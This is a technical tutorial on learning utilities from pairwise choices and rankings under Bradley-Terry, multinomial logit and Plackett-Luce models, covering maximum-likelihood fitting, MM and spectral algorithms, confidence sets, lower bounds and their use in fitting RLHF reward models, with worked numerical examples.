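# Learning utilities from choices and rankings under logit models: estimation, confidence sets, regret and sample efficiency

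## Choice models and what the learner has to estimate

A discrete choice model gives the probability that a person picks each of several options. Psychologists, economists and sports statisticians have long used such models to infer each option's utility from the choices people make. Utility is a hidden number that measures how good the option is to the people choosing. Developers of AI systems now do the same with answers that language models write, and they call the number a reward. Asking people for the number directly tends to work badly. Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, cite psychometric findings that people struggle to assign numerical scores but can reliably put options in order. People still get the order wrong some of the time, and a choice model has to describe how often.

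Suppose a person reads three answers to the same question, A, B and C, and ranks them from best to worst. The answers have utilities 1, 0 and −1, but the learner, meaning whoever collects the ranking, sees only the order. Under the logit models, the person puts A first with probability 0.665, B first with probability 0.245 and C first with probability 0.090. The person gives the correct order A, B, C with probability 0.486, so slightly more than half of all rankings contain a mistake. If the person compares only A and B, A wins with probability 0.731.

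### The three models

The Bradley-Terry model covers comparisons of two options. Writing u(a) for the utility of option a, it sets

P(a preferred to b) = exp(u(a)) / [exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b))] = σ(u(a) − u(b)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid function. A and B differ by 1, and σ(1) = 0.731. A and C differ by 2, and σ(2) = 0.881. Older texts use a positive "strength" for each option in place of the utility; the strength is exp(u).

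The multinomial logit model, MNL for short, extends the rule to any offered set S, meaning the options that the person sees in one question:

P(a chosen from S) = exp(u(a)) / [sum of exp(u(b)) over all b in S].

The three answers have weights 2.718, 1 and 0.368, which add up to 4.086. Dividing each weight by this total gives the first-choice probabilities above. When S has two members, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

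The Plackett-Luce model extends the rule once more, to rankings. The person makes an MNL choice from the whole set, removes the winner, makes another MNL choice from what remains, and carries on until nothing is left to choose. For the order A, B, C that means 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. The top place in a Plackett-Luce ranking is an MNL choice, and a ranking of two options is a Bradley-Terry comparison, so each model contains the one before it. The six possible rankings have these probabilities:

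| Ranking | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.665 × 0.731 | 0.486 |
| B, A, C | 0.245 × 0.881 | 0.216 |
| A, C, B | 0.665 × 0.269 | 0.179 |
| C, A, B | 0.090 × 0.731 | 0.066 |
| B, C, A | 0.245 × 0.119 | 0.029 |
| C, B, A | 0.090 × 0.269 | 0.024 |

A is ahead of B in three of the six rankings, and their probabilities add up to 0.731. Ignoring the other items, the order of any two items in a Plackett-Luce ranking follows the Bradley-Terry model.

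The models came from several fields. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone started from the fact that an observer judges the same pair differently on different occasions, and gave each item a position on a scale with normally distributed fluctuations around it. At about the same time, Ernst Zermelo, working on chess tournaments, wrote down the formula now named after Bradley and Terry. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) notes that they rediscovered it independently in 1952. Bradley had tasting experiments in mind. Luce derived the logit formula in 1959 from an axiom about choice probabilities, and the economist Daniel McFadden later completed the link between it and utility maximisation, according to Train (2009), in *Logit*. Plackett (1975), in *The Analysis of Permutations*, defined a distribution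 over all orderings of a set of objects and applied it to election voting data.

A small example shows how much these formulas assume. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) analyses a taste test of four variations of one product, with 372 comparisons. Four variations form six pairs, so estimating a separate probability for each pair would take six numbers. The Bradley-Terry model needs only three, because one of the four utilities just sets the zero point. Nobody in the test compared variations 3 and 4, but their fitted strengths of 0.229 and 0.143 imply that variation 3 would win 62% of the time. That prediction depends on the assumption that one number per product explains every comparison.

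### Utility plus noise

The logit formula has a second reading, as the behaviour of someone who always picks the best option but perceives each one with an error. In a random utility model the person draws a noisy utility for every option,

U(a) = u(a) + noise(a),

and picks the option for which U is largest. If the noise terms are independent and all follow the Gumbel distribution, for which P(noise < x) = exp(−exp(−x)), the result is exactly the MNL model. The proof takes a few lines. The probability density of U(a) at a value x is exp(u(a) − x) · exp(−exp(u(a) − x)). Each other option b falls below x with probability exp(−exp(u(b) − x)). Multiplying all of these together gives exp(u(a) − x) · exp(−W · exp(−x)), where W is the sum of the weights exp(u) over the offered set, and integrating over x leaves exp(u(a))/W. If the person sorts all the noisy utilities from high to low instead of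 reporting only the largest, the result is a Plackett-Luce ranking.

Conversely, McFadden (1976) reports in *Quantal Choice Analysis* that among models with independent, identically distributed noise, only this noise distribution (which he calls Weibull, now more commonly called Gumbel) gives the logit formula. Thurstone's normal noise leads to the probit model. For pairs, Bradley found that the two models give very similar results in applications. For three or more options, probit has no convenient closed form, which is a large part of why logit became the default.

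The noise can represent one person's wavering from one occasion to the next, or variation between randomly sampled people who each have fixed tastes. McFadden points out that the two are formally equivalent when each person answers once. The difference still matters to a learner who wants to please a particular person. In one of Bradley's examples, two judges each compared roast pork from pigs on three diets, five times per pair. Diet 1 won one of its ten comparisons with the first judge and seven of ten with the second. When the strengths of the three diets are scaled to add up to 1, diet 1's fitted strength is 0.05 for the first judge and 0.53 for the second. Pooling the data gives 0.25, which doesn't describe either judge.

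### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Dividing one MNL probability by another cancels the denominator, so the odds of choosing a over b are exp(u(a) − u(b)) whatever other options are available. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). In the example, the odds of A over B are 2.718 to 1 both with C present (0.665 against 0.245) and without it (0.731 against 0.269). Luce started from the assumption that the choice probabilities for a smaller set are the full-set probabilities of its options, rescaled to add up to 1. Hamilton and colleagues show that a complete system of choice probabilities satisfies this assumption if and only if every option has a positive weight and is chosen in proportion to it.

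Under IIA, a learner can combine answers to different questions because odds multiply along a chain. If the odds of choosing A over B are 2.718 to 1, and the odds of choosing B over C are also 2.718 to 1, then the odds of choosing A over C must be 7.389 to 1, which is the probability of 0.881 computed earlier. IIA is also the assumption that real choices most visibly violate, for instance when two options are near-copies of each other.

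### What comparisons cannot determine

These formulas depend only on differences in utility. Answers with utilities 101, 100 and 99 would produce the same rankings with the same frequencies as answers with utilities 1, 0 and −1, so the learner could not distinguish the two cases with any amount of data. The learner therefore has to set the zero point by convention, for example by making the utilities sum to zero or by setting one option's utility to 0.

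The unit of utility is just as arbitrary. If the noise is s times as large, the choice probabilities become proportional to exp(u/s), so utilities of 2, 0 and −2 with s = 2 give the same probabilities as utilities of 1, 0 and −1 with s = 1. Comparisons determine only the ratio u/s. Thurstone handled this by using the spread of the fluctuations as his unit. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) does the equivalent by setting s, which it calls the "temperature", to 1. The convention is harmless until someone compares utilities fitted to different groups. Suppose careless raters have the same utilities as careful ones but twice the noise. If the fitted gap between A and B is 1 for the careful raters, the careless raters prefer A to B only 62% of the time, and their fitted gap is 0.5.

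Once the scale of the noise is fixed, the learner can recover how far apart two options are in utility, as well as which is better. If A is chosen over B with frequency 0.731, the gap is log(0.731/0.269) ≈ 1, and a frequency of 0.881 gives a gap of about 2. The learner can infer these gaps because people make mistakes. If a person always chose the better option, their choices would show that A is better than B but not by how much.

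### Features, offered sets and the outside option

With thousands of products, or an unlimited supply of possible answers, a separate utility for every option is hopeless. The usual remedy is to describe each option by d measured features, collected in a vector φ(a), and to assume that utility is a weighted sum of them:

u(a) = θ · φ(a).

The learner then estimates the d weights in θ. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley Terry model* entry credits Springall with an earlier version in which the log of an option's strength is linear in measured variables. Suppose an answer's features are its number of correct points and its length in hundreds of words, with weights 1 and −0.5. Answer A makes two points in 200 words, B makes one point in 200 words, and C makes one point in 400 words, so their utilities are 1, 0 and −1, as before. The learner can also work out that a new answer with three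 points in 400 words has utility 1, even though nobody has compared it with another answer.

Under this assumption, a comparison of a and b depends on θ only through θ · (φ(a) − φ(b)). Answers A and B have the same length, so comparing them, however often, gives no information about the weight on length. To learn every weight, the learner needs comparisons whose feature differences span the feature space. Theorems about the linear model usually also assume that the norm of θ is at most a known number B (unrelated to answer B). Zhu and colleagues also require the entries of θ to sum to zero. When each option has its own indicator feature, so that θ is the list of utilities, this requirement fixes the constant that could otherwise be added to every utility.

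In shops and on websites, the learner also decides which options to offer, usually at most K at a time, and the customer may take none of them. Papers on such problems represent taking none as an outside option with a known weight v0. Setting v0 = 1 gives this option utility 0, which sets the zero point for the other options' utilities. If the three answers were products and v0 = 1, a customer would buy A with probability 0.534 and buy nothing with probability 0.197.

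Because customers can choose the outside option, offering a larger set brings in more buyers, but it also draws some of them away from the more profitable items. Suppose a product with utility 1 earns 10 and a product with utility 0 earns 4. Offering only the more profitable product earns an average of 10 × 2.718/3.718 = 7.31 per customer, while offering both earns 6.61.

### Three yardsticks

Estimation error is the distance between the fitted parameters and the true ones. For linear utilities, theorems often use a distance that depends on the data, namely the root-mean-square error in the predicted utility gap between the two options compared, taken over the n questions. This error can be small even when the estimate is badly wrong about options that differ in ways the compared pairs did not.

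The suboptimality gap is the utility lost by the learner's final policy, where a policy is a rule for picking an option in each situation. Zhu and colleagues define it for an AI system as the reward of the best answer minus the reward of the answer the policy picks, averaged over prompts (the users' requests). A smaller estimation error does not guarantee a smaller gap. For example, one learner might estimate the utilities of A, B and C as 3, 0 and −3, while another estimates them as 0.3, 0.5 and −0.8. The ordinary distance from the truth is 2.83 for the first learner and 0.88 for the second, but the first picks A and loses nothing, while the second picks B and loses one unit of utility.

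Regret applies when the learner acts while still learning. It is the total utility or revenue lost over T rounds, compared with offering the best option or the best set every time. A learner that shows B in 10 rounds out of 100 and A in the rest has a regret of 10. A shop that keeps offering both products in the example above adds 0.70 to its regret with every customer. Regret includes losses from experiments, whereas the suboptimality gap ignores whatever the learner tried along the way. Regret therefore suits a shop that tries out its range on paying customers, while the suboptimality gap better suits a laboratory that pays raters to compare answers and releases a model afterwards.

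### Comparisons in AI training

The AI procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes its basic form. Developers start from a language model that can already follow instructions, sample several answers to each prompt, and have people compare or rank them. They fit a reward model to the comparisons, typically by adding to a language model a small linear layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and answer into one number. This is the linear utility model with learned features, although developers often keep training the features too. Then they adjust the original model, now called the policy, so that its answers score well. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final stage; Tülu 3, a later open model, used about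 a million preference pairs. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes tasks, such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

Since the reward model is only an estimate, developers do not let the policy chase its scores without limit. They maximise

expected reward − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model).

The KL divergence is the average, over answers drawn from the policy, of the log of the policy's probability for an answer divided by the starting model's. It is zero when the two agree and grows as the policy moves away, so the second term penalizes moving, with a weight β that the developers set. The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the starting model gives A, B and C one third each and β = 1, the trained policy gives them 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, which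 are also the probabilities that a person chooses each one first. With β = 0.5, it gives A 0.867.

Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt leaves this policy unchanged, so the missing zero point does no harm. The missing unit matters more because the fitted rewards are in units of the raters' noise, and doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. If the careless raters replace the careful ones, all the fitted rewards halve, and at the same β the policy stays closer to its starting point, even though both groups have the same opinion of the answers.

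## Fitting utilities to choices and rankings

The learner usually estimates the utilities by maximum likelihood, picking the values that make the observed answers most probable. If the answers are independent, their joint probability is the product of their individual probabilities, and its negative logarithm is a sum with one term per answer. The best fit minimises this sum, called the loss.

### The loss for each kind of answer

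When someone prefers a to b, the comparison adds this term to the loss:

−log σ(u(a) − u(b)) = log(1 + exp(u(b) − u(a))).

When someone chooses a from an offered set S, the choice adds

log[sum of exp(u(b)) over all b in S] − u(a),

where S includes the outside option if there is one. A ranking a₁, a₂, …, a_K, best first, adds a term of the same form for every place except the last:

sum over j from 1 to K − 1 of { log[exp(u(a_j)) + … + exp(u(a_K))] − u(a_j) }.

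A program that fits choices can therefore also fit rankings, as *Spectral Survival Analysis* (2025) notes.

If utilities are linear, u(a) = θ · φ(a), the loss is a convex function of θ, so any local minimum is also a global one. For a single choice from S, the gradient of the loss term is the average of φ(b) under the current choice probabilities, minus φ of the chosen option. Differentiating again gives the curvature matrix, which is the covariance matrix of φ(b) under the same probabilities. The curvature in any direction w is therefore the variance of w · φ(b), which cannot be negative. For a pair with feature difference z = φ(a) − φ(b), the curvature matrix is p(1 − p) · zzᵀ, where p is the probability that a wins and p(1 − p) is the slope of the sigmoid.

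Many developers use a simpler loss for rankings. Rank-breaking replaces the ranking by all the pairwise comparisons it implies and treats them as independent:

sum over all j < k of −log σ(u(a_j) − u(a_k)).

For the ranking A, B, C with utilities 1, 0 and −1, the full ranking loss is 0.721 and the rank-breaking loss is 0.753. They differ because rank-breaking treats the three pairs as independent, and they are not. Three independent comparisons would form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, 13% of the time, but a ranking cannot contain a cycle. The true utilities still minimise the expected value of each pair's term in the rank-breaking loss, because any two items in a Plackett-Luce ranking follow the Bradley-Terry model. Zhu and colleagues prove that both estimators converge to the true parameters and that the full ranking estimator has the smaller large-sample variance.

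For InstructGPT, OpenAI's raters ranked 4 to 9 answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. According to Lambert, scattering these pairs through the training data made the reward model overfit, because pairs from the same prompt are highly correlated. The developers instead put all of a prompt's pairs in the same batch and averaged their losses, which also kept the prompts with the longest rankings from dominating. Starling, another early model trained with RLHF, used the full ranking loss.

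### One pair, a hundred comparisons

Suppose A beats B in 73 of 100 comparisons. The loss is −73 log σ(g) − 27 log σ(−g), where g = u(A) − u(B) is the utility gap. Its derivative is 100σ(g) − 73, which is zero when σ(g) = 0.73, so the estimated gap is ln(73/27) = 0.99. The loss's second derivative at this gap is 100 × 0.73 × 0.27 = 19.7. The standard error is one divided by the square root of this second derivative, or 0.23.

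If A wins 98 times instead, the estimated gap is ln(98/2) = 3.89. The curvature falls to 1.96 and the standard error rises to 0.71. The last column of the table gives the number of comparisons that would bring the standard error down to 0.23.

| A's wins out of 100 | Estimated gap | Slope p(1 − p) | Standard error | Comparisons needed for 0.23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.20 | about 80 |
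| 73 | 0.99 | 0.197 | 0.23 | 100 |
| 90 | 2.20 | 0.090 | 0.33 | about 220 |
| 98 | 3.89 | 0.020 | 0.71 | about 1,000 |

Lopsided comparisons give imprecise estimates of utility differences because the estimate depends on a few upsets. If A won 99 of 100 comparisons instead of 98, the estimate would rise from 3.89 to 4.60, but winning 74 instead of 73 would raise it only from 0.99 to 1.05. The win probability itself is estimated more precisely when it is near 1, with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points at 98 wins and 4.4 points at 73. But the sigmoid is so flat there that a small change in probability corresponds to a large change in utility.

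Even 0.71 understates the uncertainty. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, warns against reading such numbers as the true standard deviation of the estimate, because the estimate has a positive probability of being infinite. If A's real chance of winning is 0.98, A wins all 100 comparisons 13% of the time, and then no finite utility gap fits best.

### Computing the fit

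With more than two options there is generally no closed-form solution, and the learner has to iterate. For linear utilities and pairwise data, the loss is that of a logistic regression on the feature differences z, without an intercept, so standard statistical software can fit it. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* describes a package that sets up this regression. Adding an intercept measures home advantage in sport, as Hunter notes, and in comparisons of AI answers it could measure how much raters favour whichever answer they see first.

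An older method needs only sums and divisions. Write γ = exp(u) for the strength of an option, W(i) for its total number of wins and N(i, j) for the number of times i met j. Each round replaces every strength by

new γ(i) = W(i) / [sum over j of N(i, j) / (γ(i) + γ(j))].

Suppose the learner has compared each pair of A, B and C 100 times, and A beat B 73 times, B beat C 73 times and A beat C 88 times. The win totals are 161, 100 and 39. Starting from equal strengths of 1, the first round gives strengths of 1.61, 1.00 and 0.39, so the gap in log strength between A and B is 0.48. The next four rounds bring the gap to 0.70, 0.83, 0.90 and 0.94, and it settles at 0.995. At that point, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

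Hunter explains that each step of the procedure minimises an upper bound on the loss. The loss is hard to minimise directly because its log(γ(i) + γ(j)) terms link the options together. A logarithm lies below its tangent lines, so replacing each of these terms by its tangent at the current strengths gives an upper bound that equals the loss there. Minimising this bound therefore never raises the loss, and it splits into a separate, easy problem for each option. Hunter applies the same steps to the likelihood, which has the opposite sign, so the method is called minorise-maximise, or MM.

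Hunter's example is the 2002 season of NASCAR, the American motor-racing series, with 83 drivers and 36 races. MM needed 26 rounds and 0.22 million arithmetic operations. A version of Newton's method, which uses the full curvature matrix, took 10 rounds but 14.45 million operations. Plain Newton's method behaved erratically, so Hunter had to use MM steps in the early rounds. One driver, who had raced once and come fourth, got a utility of 4.15 with a standard error of 1.57. Another had entered all 36 races and still had a standard error of 1.05. These standard errors are easy to misread because Hunter set the zero point at a driver who raced only once, and uncertainty about that driver affects all of them. A learner who wants to know whether A is better than B should compute the standard error of the difference between their utilities.

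MM does not always converge so quickly. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes Newman's rearrangement of the update, which often converges much faster. However, it can diverge if the program updates all the strengths at once and the options form two groups with almost all comparisons between the groups.

Spectral methods estimate utilities using a random walk over the options. From option i, the walk moves to option j with a probability proportional to the fraction of their comparisons that j won, and otherwise stays at i. The walk spends more time at strong options, so the long-run share of time at each option estimates its strength. This works because, if the shares are proportional to exp(u), the flow from i to j is proportional to exp(u(i)) · exp(u(j)) / [exp(u(i)) + exp(u(j))], which is the same in both directions, so the flows balance.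 For the 300 comparisons above, the estimated shares are 0.664, 0.245 and 0.091, compared with true values of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

*Spectral Ranking Inferences based on General Multiway Comparisons* (2023) extends the method to choices among several options and reports that it takes only one eigenvector computation. *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking* (2017) shows that the random walk, despite needing less computation, is as good as penalised maximum likelihood at picking out the best few items. Neither method in this form uses features, so neither can score a new option.

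AI developers train reward models by gradient descent on the pairwise loss. Each step raises the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected answer's, in proportion to 1 − σ(gap), where the gap is the preferred score minus the rejected score. This factor is 0.73 for a pair that the model ranks wrongly by 1 and 0.018 for a pair that it ranks correctly by 4. The loss is still convex in the scores but not in the network's weights, so training is no longer guaranteed to find a global minimum. Lambert reports that developers usually go through the data only once to avoid overfitting. Some raters also say how strongly they prefer an answer. Meta used these ratings for Llama 2 by subtracting a margin from the gap inside the sigmoid, but dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

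### Updating after every answer

A learner who keeps asking questions needs a new estimate after each answer. Refitting the model uses all the earlier answers, so each round takes more computation than the last. The Elo ratings used in chess avoid this. After each game, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls by a fixed step times the probability the model gave to the other result. Fang and colleagues point out that this update is a gradient step on the Bradley-Terry loss. With a fixed step, however, a rating keeps fluctuating no matter how many games a player has played.

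Online mirror descent adjusts the step to what the learner already knows. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, apply it to pairwise comparisons with linear utilities. Let y be 1 if the first option won and 0 otherwise, and let p = σ(z · θ_t) be the predicted probability of that win. The new estimate is

θ_{t+1} = the θ with ‖θ‖ ≤ B that minimises g · θ + (1/2η) · (θ − θ_t)ᵀ M (θ − θ_t),

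where

g = (p − y) · z and M = H_t + η · p(1 − p) · zzᵀ.

Here η is a step size, and H_t is λ times the identity matrix plus the curvature matrices of all earlier comparisons. The first part of the objective favours values of θ that better explain the latest answer, and the second penalises changes to θ in directions that earlier answers have already determined well. The learner can solve this directly by computing θ_t − η · M⁻¹g and, if the result breaks the norm bound, moving to the nearest allowed point as measured by M. It then adds the latest comparison's curvature matrix, evaluated at the new estimate, to H_t and can discard the answer.

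When A and B are the only options, θ is the gap between them and z = 1. Suppose η = λ = 1 and the estimated gap starts at 0. If A wins, g = −0.5 and M = 1.25, so the estimate rises to 0.4. After a hundred more comparisons, with the estimate near 1, M is about 21, so a win for A adds 0.013 to the estimate and a loss subtracts 0.035. At a gap of 1, wins are 2.7 times as common as losses, so the two changes cancel on average.

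The computation per round does not grow with the number of rounds. Over T rounds, Li and colleagues give a total time of order T, compared with T² log T for refitting every round. The learner also stores a d-by-d matrix instead of the full history. *Improved Online Confidence Bounds for Multinomial Logistic Bandits* (Lee and Oh, 2025) uses the same kind of update for choices from a set of up to K options, which takes order Kd³ time per round. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2025) treats a ranking as a series of such updates. The full ranking loss needs at most K updates, which take order K²d³ time, and rank-breaking needs at most K(K − 1)/2, which take order K³d³.

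Li and colleagues tried their method on a reward model with 4,096 features from Llama-3-8B, an open language model. With 6,400 randomly selected comparisons, online updates took 1,456 seconds and reached 69.0% accuracy on held-out preferences. Maximum likelihood took 4,876 seconds and reached 69.5%, a difference within the noise. The implementation departs from the theory by approximating the matrix calculations. A bigger problem is that the paper's accuracy lemma requires a λ of about 1.1 million at this number of features, if all feature vectors have length at most 1 and B = 1. The 6,400 comparisons can add at most 6,400 to H in any direction, so with that λ the estimate would barely move from its starting point.

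### When the data do not determine a fit

If A wins all 100 comparisons with B, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their utilities grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. The loss is 0.67 at a gap of 5 and 0.005 at a gap of 10. The estimate the software reports mostly reflects its stopping rule. A large estimate with an even larger standard error is a sign of this problem; at a gap of 10, the standard error is about 15. Fang and colleagues give the general condition, due to Ford, that a unique finite fit exists if and only if, however one divides the options into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Four of the 87 drivers in the NASCAR season finished last in every race they entered, so Hunter had to remove them before fitting the other 83.

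When utilities are modeled as a weighted sum of features, the same failure is called separation. It occurs when some set of weights ranks the winner above the loser in every comparison, because multiplying those weights by ever larger numbers keeps lowering the loss. For example, if the shorter answer always won, the weight on length would go to minus infinity. Separation is guaranteed when the feature differences are linearly independent, which is possible only if there are no more comparisons than features. A reward model with 4,096 features can fit 3,000 comparisons perfectly, and its scores will then grow as long as training continues.

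The usual remedy is regularisation. A ridge penalty adds (λ/2) · ‖θ‖² to the loss. If A beats B 100 times in a row, penalising the gap between them this way gives an estimate of 3.36 with λ = 1 and 5.24 with λ = 0.1. Adding invented data has a similar effect, and Fang and colleagues note that one common Bayesian prior is equivalent to doing so. Adding half a win for each side gives a gap of 5.30. A norm bound that caps the gap at 5 gives an estimate of 5. All of these estimates are finite, but their size is set by the learner's assumption. The comparisons alone support only a lower limit on the gap, since 100 straight wins would have a probability under 5% if the gap were below about 3.5.

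A very weak penalty also brings back some of the original difficulty. *Convergence Rates of Gradient Descent and MM Algorithms for Bradley-Terry Models* (Vojnovic, Yun and Zhou, 2020) shows that convergence can become arbitrarily slow as the prior becomes flatter. When the size of the gap between A and B matters, the learner does better to compare each with an option of intermediate quality, so that upsets occur in both comparisons.

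A different problem arises when no comparisons link one group of options to another. Suppose raters compare A with B and C with D, but never across the pairs. Adding 10 to the utilities of both C and D leaves the loss unchanged, so a line of solutions minimizes it. Fits from different starting points will then give different gaps between A and C. The curvature matrix will also have an extra zero eigenvalue, besides the one for the arbitrary zero point.

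A ridge penalty on the utilities only hides the problem, because it makes the utilities in each group average zero, which assumes that the groups are equally good. If A and B came from a strong model and C and D from a weak one, the better weak answer could get a higher utility than the worse strong one. Solving the problem requires adding enough comparisons between the groups that each group wins at least once.

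Preference data for language models seem to fall far short of this standard. Fang and colleagues list HH-RLHF, a public dataset about helpful and harmless answers, as having 160,000 comparisons among 320,000 answers. Each answer appears only once on average, so a typical answer has either won or lost its only comparison, and fitting a separate utility to each answer would be impossible. A reward model avoids the problem by using one function for all prompts, so a comparison under one prompt helps estimate the scores under another. The comparisons then need only span the feature space.

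They fail to do so when a feature never differs within a question. The language of the prompt, for example, is the same for both answers, so its weight stays at its starting value. A learner that only ranks answers to the same prompt can drop this feature without harm. But if French speakers prefer shorter answers, the learner needs a feature that multiplies language by length, which does differ between the two answers. Two features that always change together cause the same problem, but it is harder to notice. If every longer answer also makes more correct points, the comparisons determine the combined effect of length and points but not how to divide it between them. The matrix of summed zzᵀ then has an eigenvalue at or near zero, and the corresponding eigenvector gives the combination of features that the next questions should vary.

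## Building confidence sets for logit feedback

A confidence set contains the parameter values that remain plausible given the data, and is built to include the true value with a chosen probability 1 − δ, often 95%. The standard errors in the previous section are enough to build one for a single pair compared a fixed number of times. The learner needs a more careful argument when there are many features or when questions depend on earlier answers.

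### The error bound for a fixed dataset

Suppose the learner chose all n pairs before seeing any answers. In comparison i, let z_i be the feature difference between the two options, p_i the true probability that the first one wins, and y_i the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss). Let Σ be the average of the matrices z_i z_iᵀ. If the estimate θ̂ differs from the true θ* by Δ, the root-mean-square error in the predicted utility gaps is √(ΔᵀΣΔ), written ‖Δ‖_Σ. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

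‖Δ‖_Σ ≤ C · κ · √[(d + log(1/δ))/n],

where C is a universal constant and κ is one divided by the smallest slope that can occur. The proof combines a fact about the gradient with a fact about the curvature.

The gradient of the average loss at the true parameter, known as the score, is

g = (1/n) · [sum of (p_i − y_i) · z_i].

Each term of the score g has mean zero because y_i equals 1 with probability p_i. The natural measure of the score's size is gᵀΣ⁻¹g, which has expected value at most d/(4n) because p_i − y_i has variance at most 1/4. The terms are also independent and bounded, so by a concentration inequality, gᵀΣ⁻¹g is at most a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/n with probability at least 1 − δ.

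The curvature matrix of the average loss is the average of slope · z_i z_iᵀ, and no slope is below 1/κ. Moving from θ* to θ̂ therefore changes the loss by at least g · Δ + ‖Δ‖²_Σ/(2κ). But θ̂ minimises the loss, so the change cannot be positive. This gives

‖Δ‖²_Σ/(2κ) ≤ −g · Δ ≤ √(gᵀΣ⁻¹g) · ‖Δ‖_Σ,

and dividing by ‖Δ‖_Σ gives the theorem. If the comparisons do not span the feature space, Σ has no inverse. Zhu and colleagues then replace Σ by Σ + λI, where I is the identity matrix, which adds λB² under the square root.

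The constant κ must cover every utility difference that can occur. If feature vectors have length at most L and θ has length at most B, utilities lie between −LB and LB, so their differences lie between −2LB and 2LB. Zhu and colleagues' proof for pairs and their theorem for rank-breaking both use the slope at 2LB, but their statement of the pairwise result uses LB. With LB = 5, the slope at LB would give κ = 150, while the correct slope, at 2LB, gives κ = 22,028. Their theorem for the full ranking loss uses exp(4LB), about 485 million for the same LB, and multiplies the error by a further K², a factor they consider loose.

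The factor √(d/n) is more informative than κ. In large samples, the average squared error in the predicted gaps is d/n when each comparison is weighted by its slope. For a reward model with 4,096 fixed features, 160,000 comparisons and a slope of 0.2 throughout, the typical error in a predicted gap is √(5 × 4,096/160,000) = 0.36 if the linear model holds exactly. This error is small relative to a gap of 2 but exceeds a gap of 0.3.

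### From the bound to an interval

A bound r on ‖Δ‖_Σ gives an interval for any new pair. If the new pair has feature difference w, its true utility gap lies within

r · √(wᵀΣ⁻¹w)

of the predicted one. The square root is large when w points in a direction that few comparisons explored.

Suppose the features are again the number of correct points and the length in hundreds of words. In 90 comparisons, the answers differ by one point and have the same length. In the other 10, they differ by 100 words and have the same number of points. With slopes of 0.2, the standard error is 0.24 for the weight on points and 0.71 for the weight on length. The typical error in the estimated utility difference is 0.32 over the pairs in the data, but the standard error is 1.41 for two equally correct answers that differ by 200 words. A reward model can therefore predict comparisons like those in its training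 data well and still be unreliable about answers much longer than any that raters compared.

Rank-breaking needs an extra correction, because standard software then returns standard errors that are too small. Zhu and colleagues give the right large-sample covariance matrix,

V = M⁻¹ · E[GGᵀ] · M⁻¹,

where M is the expected curvature of one ranking's loss and G is that ranking's contribution to the score. Software that treats the pairs as independent reports M⁻¹. If K options have equal utilities, working out both matrices shows that the true variance is (K + 1)/3 times the reported one. For K = 2 the two agree. For rankings of nine answers the standard errors are too small by a factor of 1.8, and a nominal 95% interval contains the truth only about 72% of the time.

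These results also assume fixed features. If developers keep training the whole network, the model is no longer linear. Zhu and colleagues' bound for that case contains a term that does not shrink as n grows and that depends on how strongly the reward function curves in its parameters. An interval computed from the last layer alone does not account for error in the learned features.

### What no estimator can improve on

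Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) show in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* that no estimator can beat the √(d/n) rate in the worst case when each of d items has its own utility between −B and B. For every estimator, there is some set of utilities for which the expected squared error, averaged over the gaps compared, is at least of order d/n. Maximum likelihood achieves this rate.

The lower bound comes from a limit on how much evidence the answers can provide, measured by KL divergence. If two candidate sets of utilities predict gaps that differ by ε, their distributions of answers to one comparison have a KL divergence of at most ε²/8. With d items, one can construct a collection of candidates that are all roughly ε apart and whose number grows exponentially with d. Identifying the true one from n comparisons takes evidence of order d, so n · ε² must be at least of order d.

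The upper and lower bounds scale the same way with n and d, but their constants depend on B. Ignoring universal constants, the bounds differ by a factor of about 54 when B = 1 and by more than 10¹¹ when B = 5. Shah and colleagues prove that the worst-case error is infinite without some limit on B, for the same reason that 100 straight wins have no finite best fit.

The rate d/n holds for any choice of pairs that connects all the items. The choice matters when the learner wants the utilities themselves, because the learner may need the gap between two items never compared directly. Shah and colleagues represent the choice as a graph, with a node for each item and an edge for each compared pair. When each item has its own indicator feature, the Σ above is the graph's Laplacian matrix. Its smallest eigenvalue is always zero, and its second-smallest, λ₂, measures how well the comparisons tie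 together the most loosely connected groups of items.

The total squared error in the utilities is at most of order d/(λ₂n). The eigenvalues add up to 2, so λ₂ is at most 2/(d − 1), and the best possible total is of order d²/n. Comparing every pair equally often achieves this, as does a star, in which one item is compared with each of the others. In a chain, where each item is compared only with its neighbours, the worst-case error lies between orders d³/n and d⁴/n. The same bounds apply to a barbell, which is two fully compared groups joined by a single pair. With 100 items in a barbell, only one comparison in 2,451 gives information about the gap between the groups.

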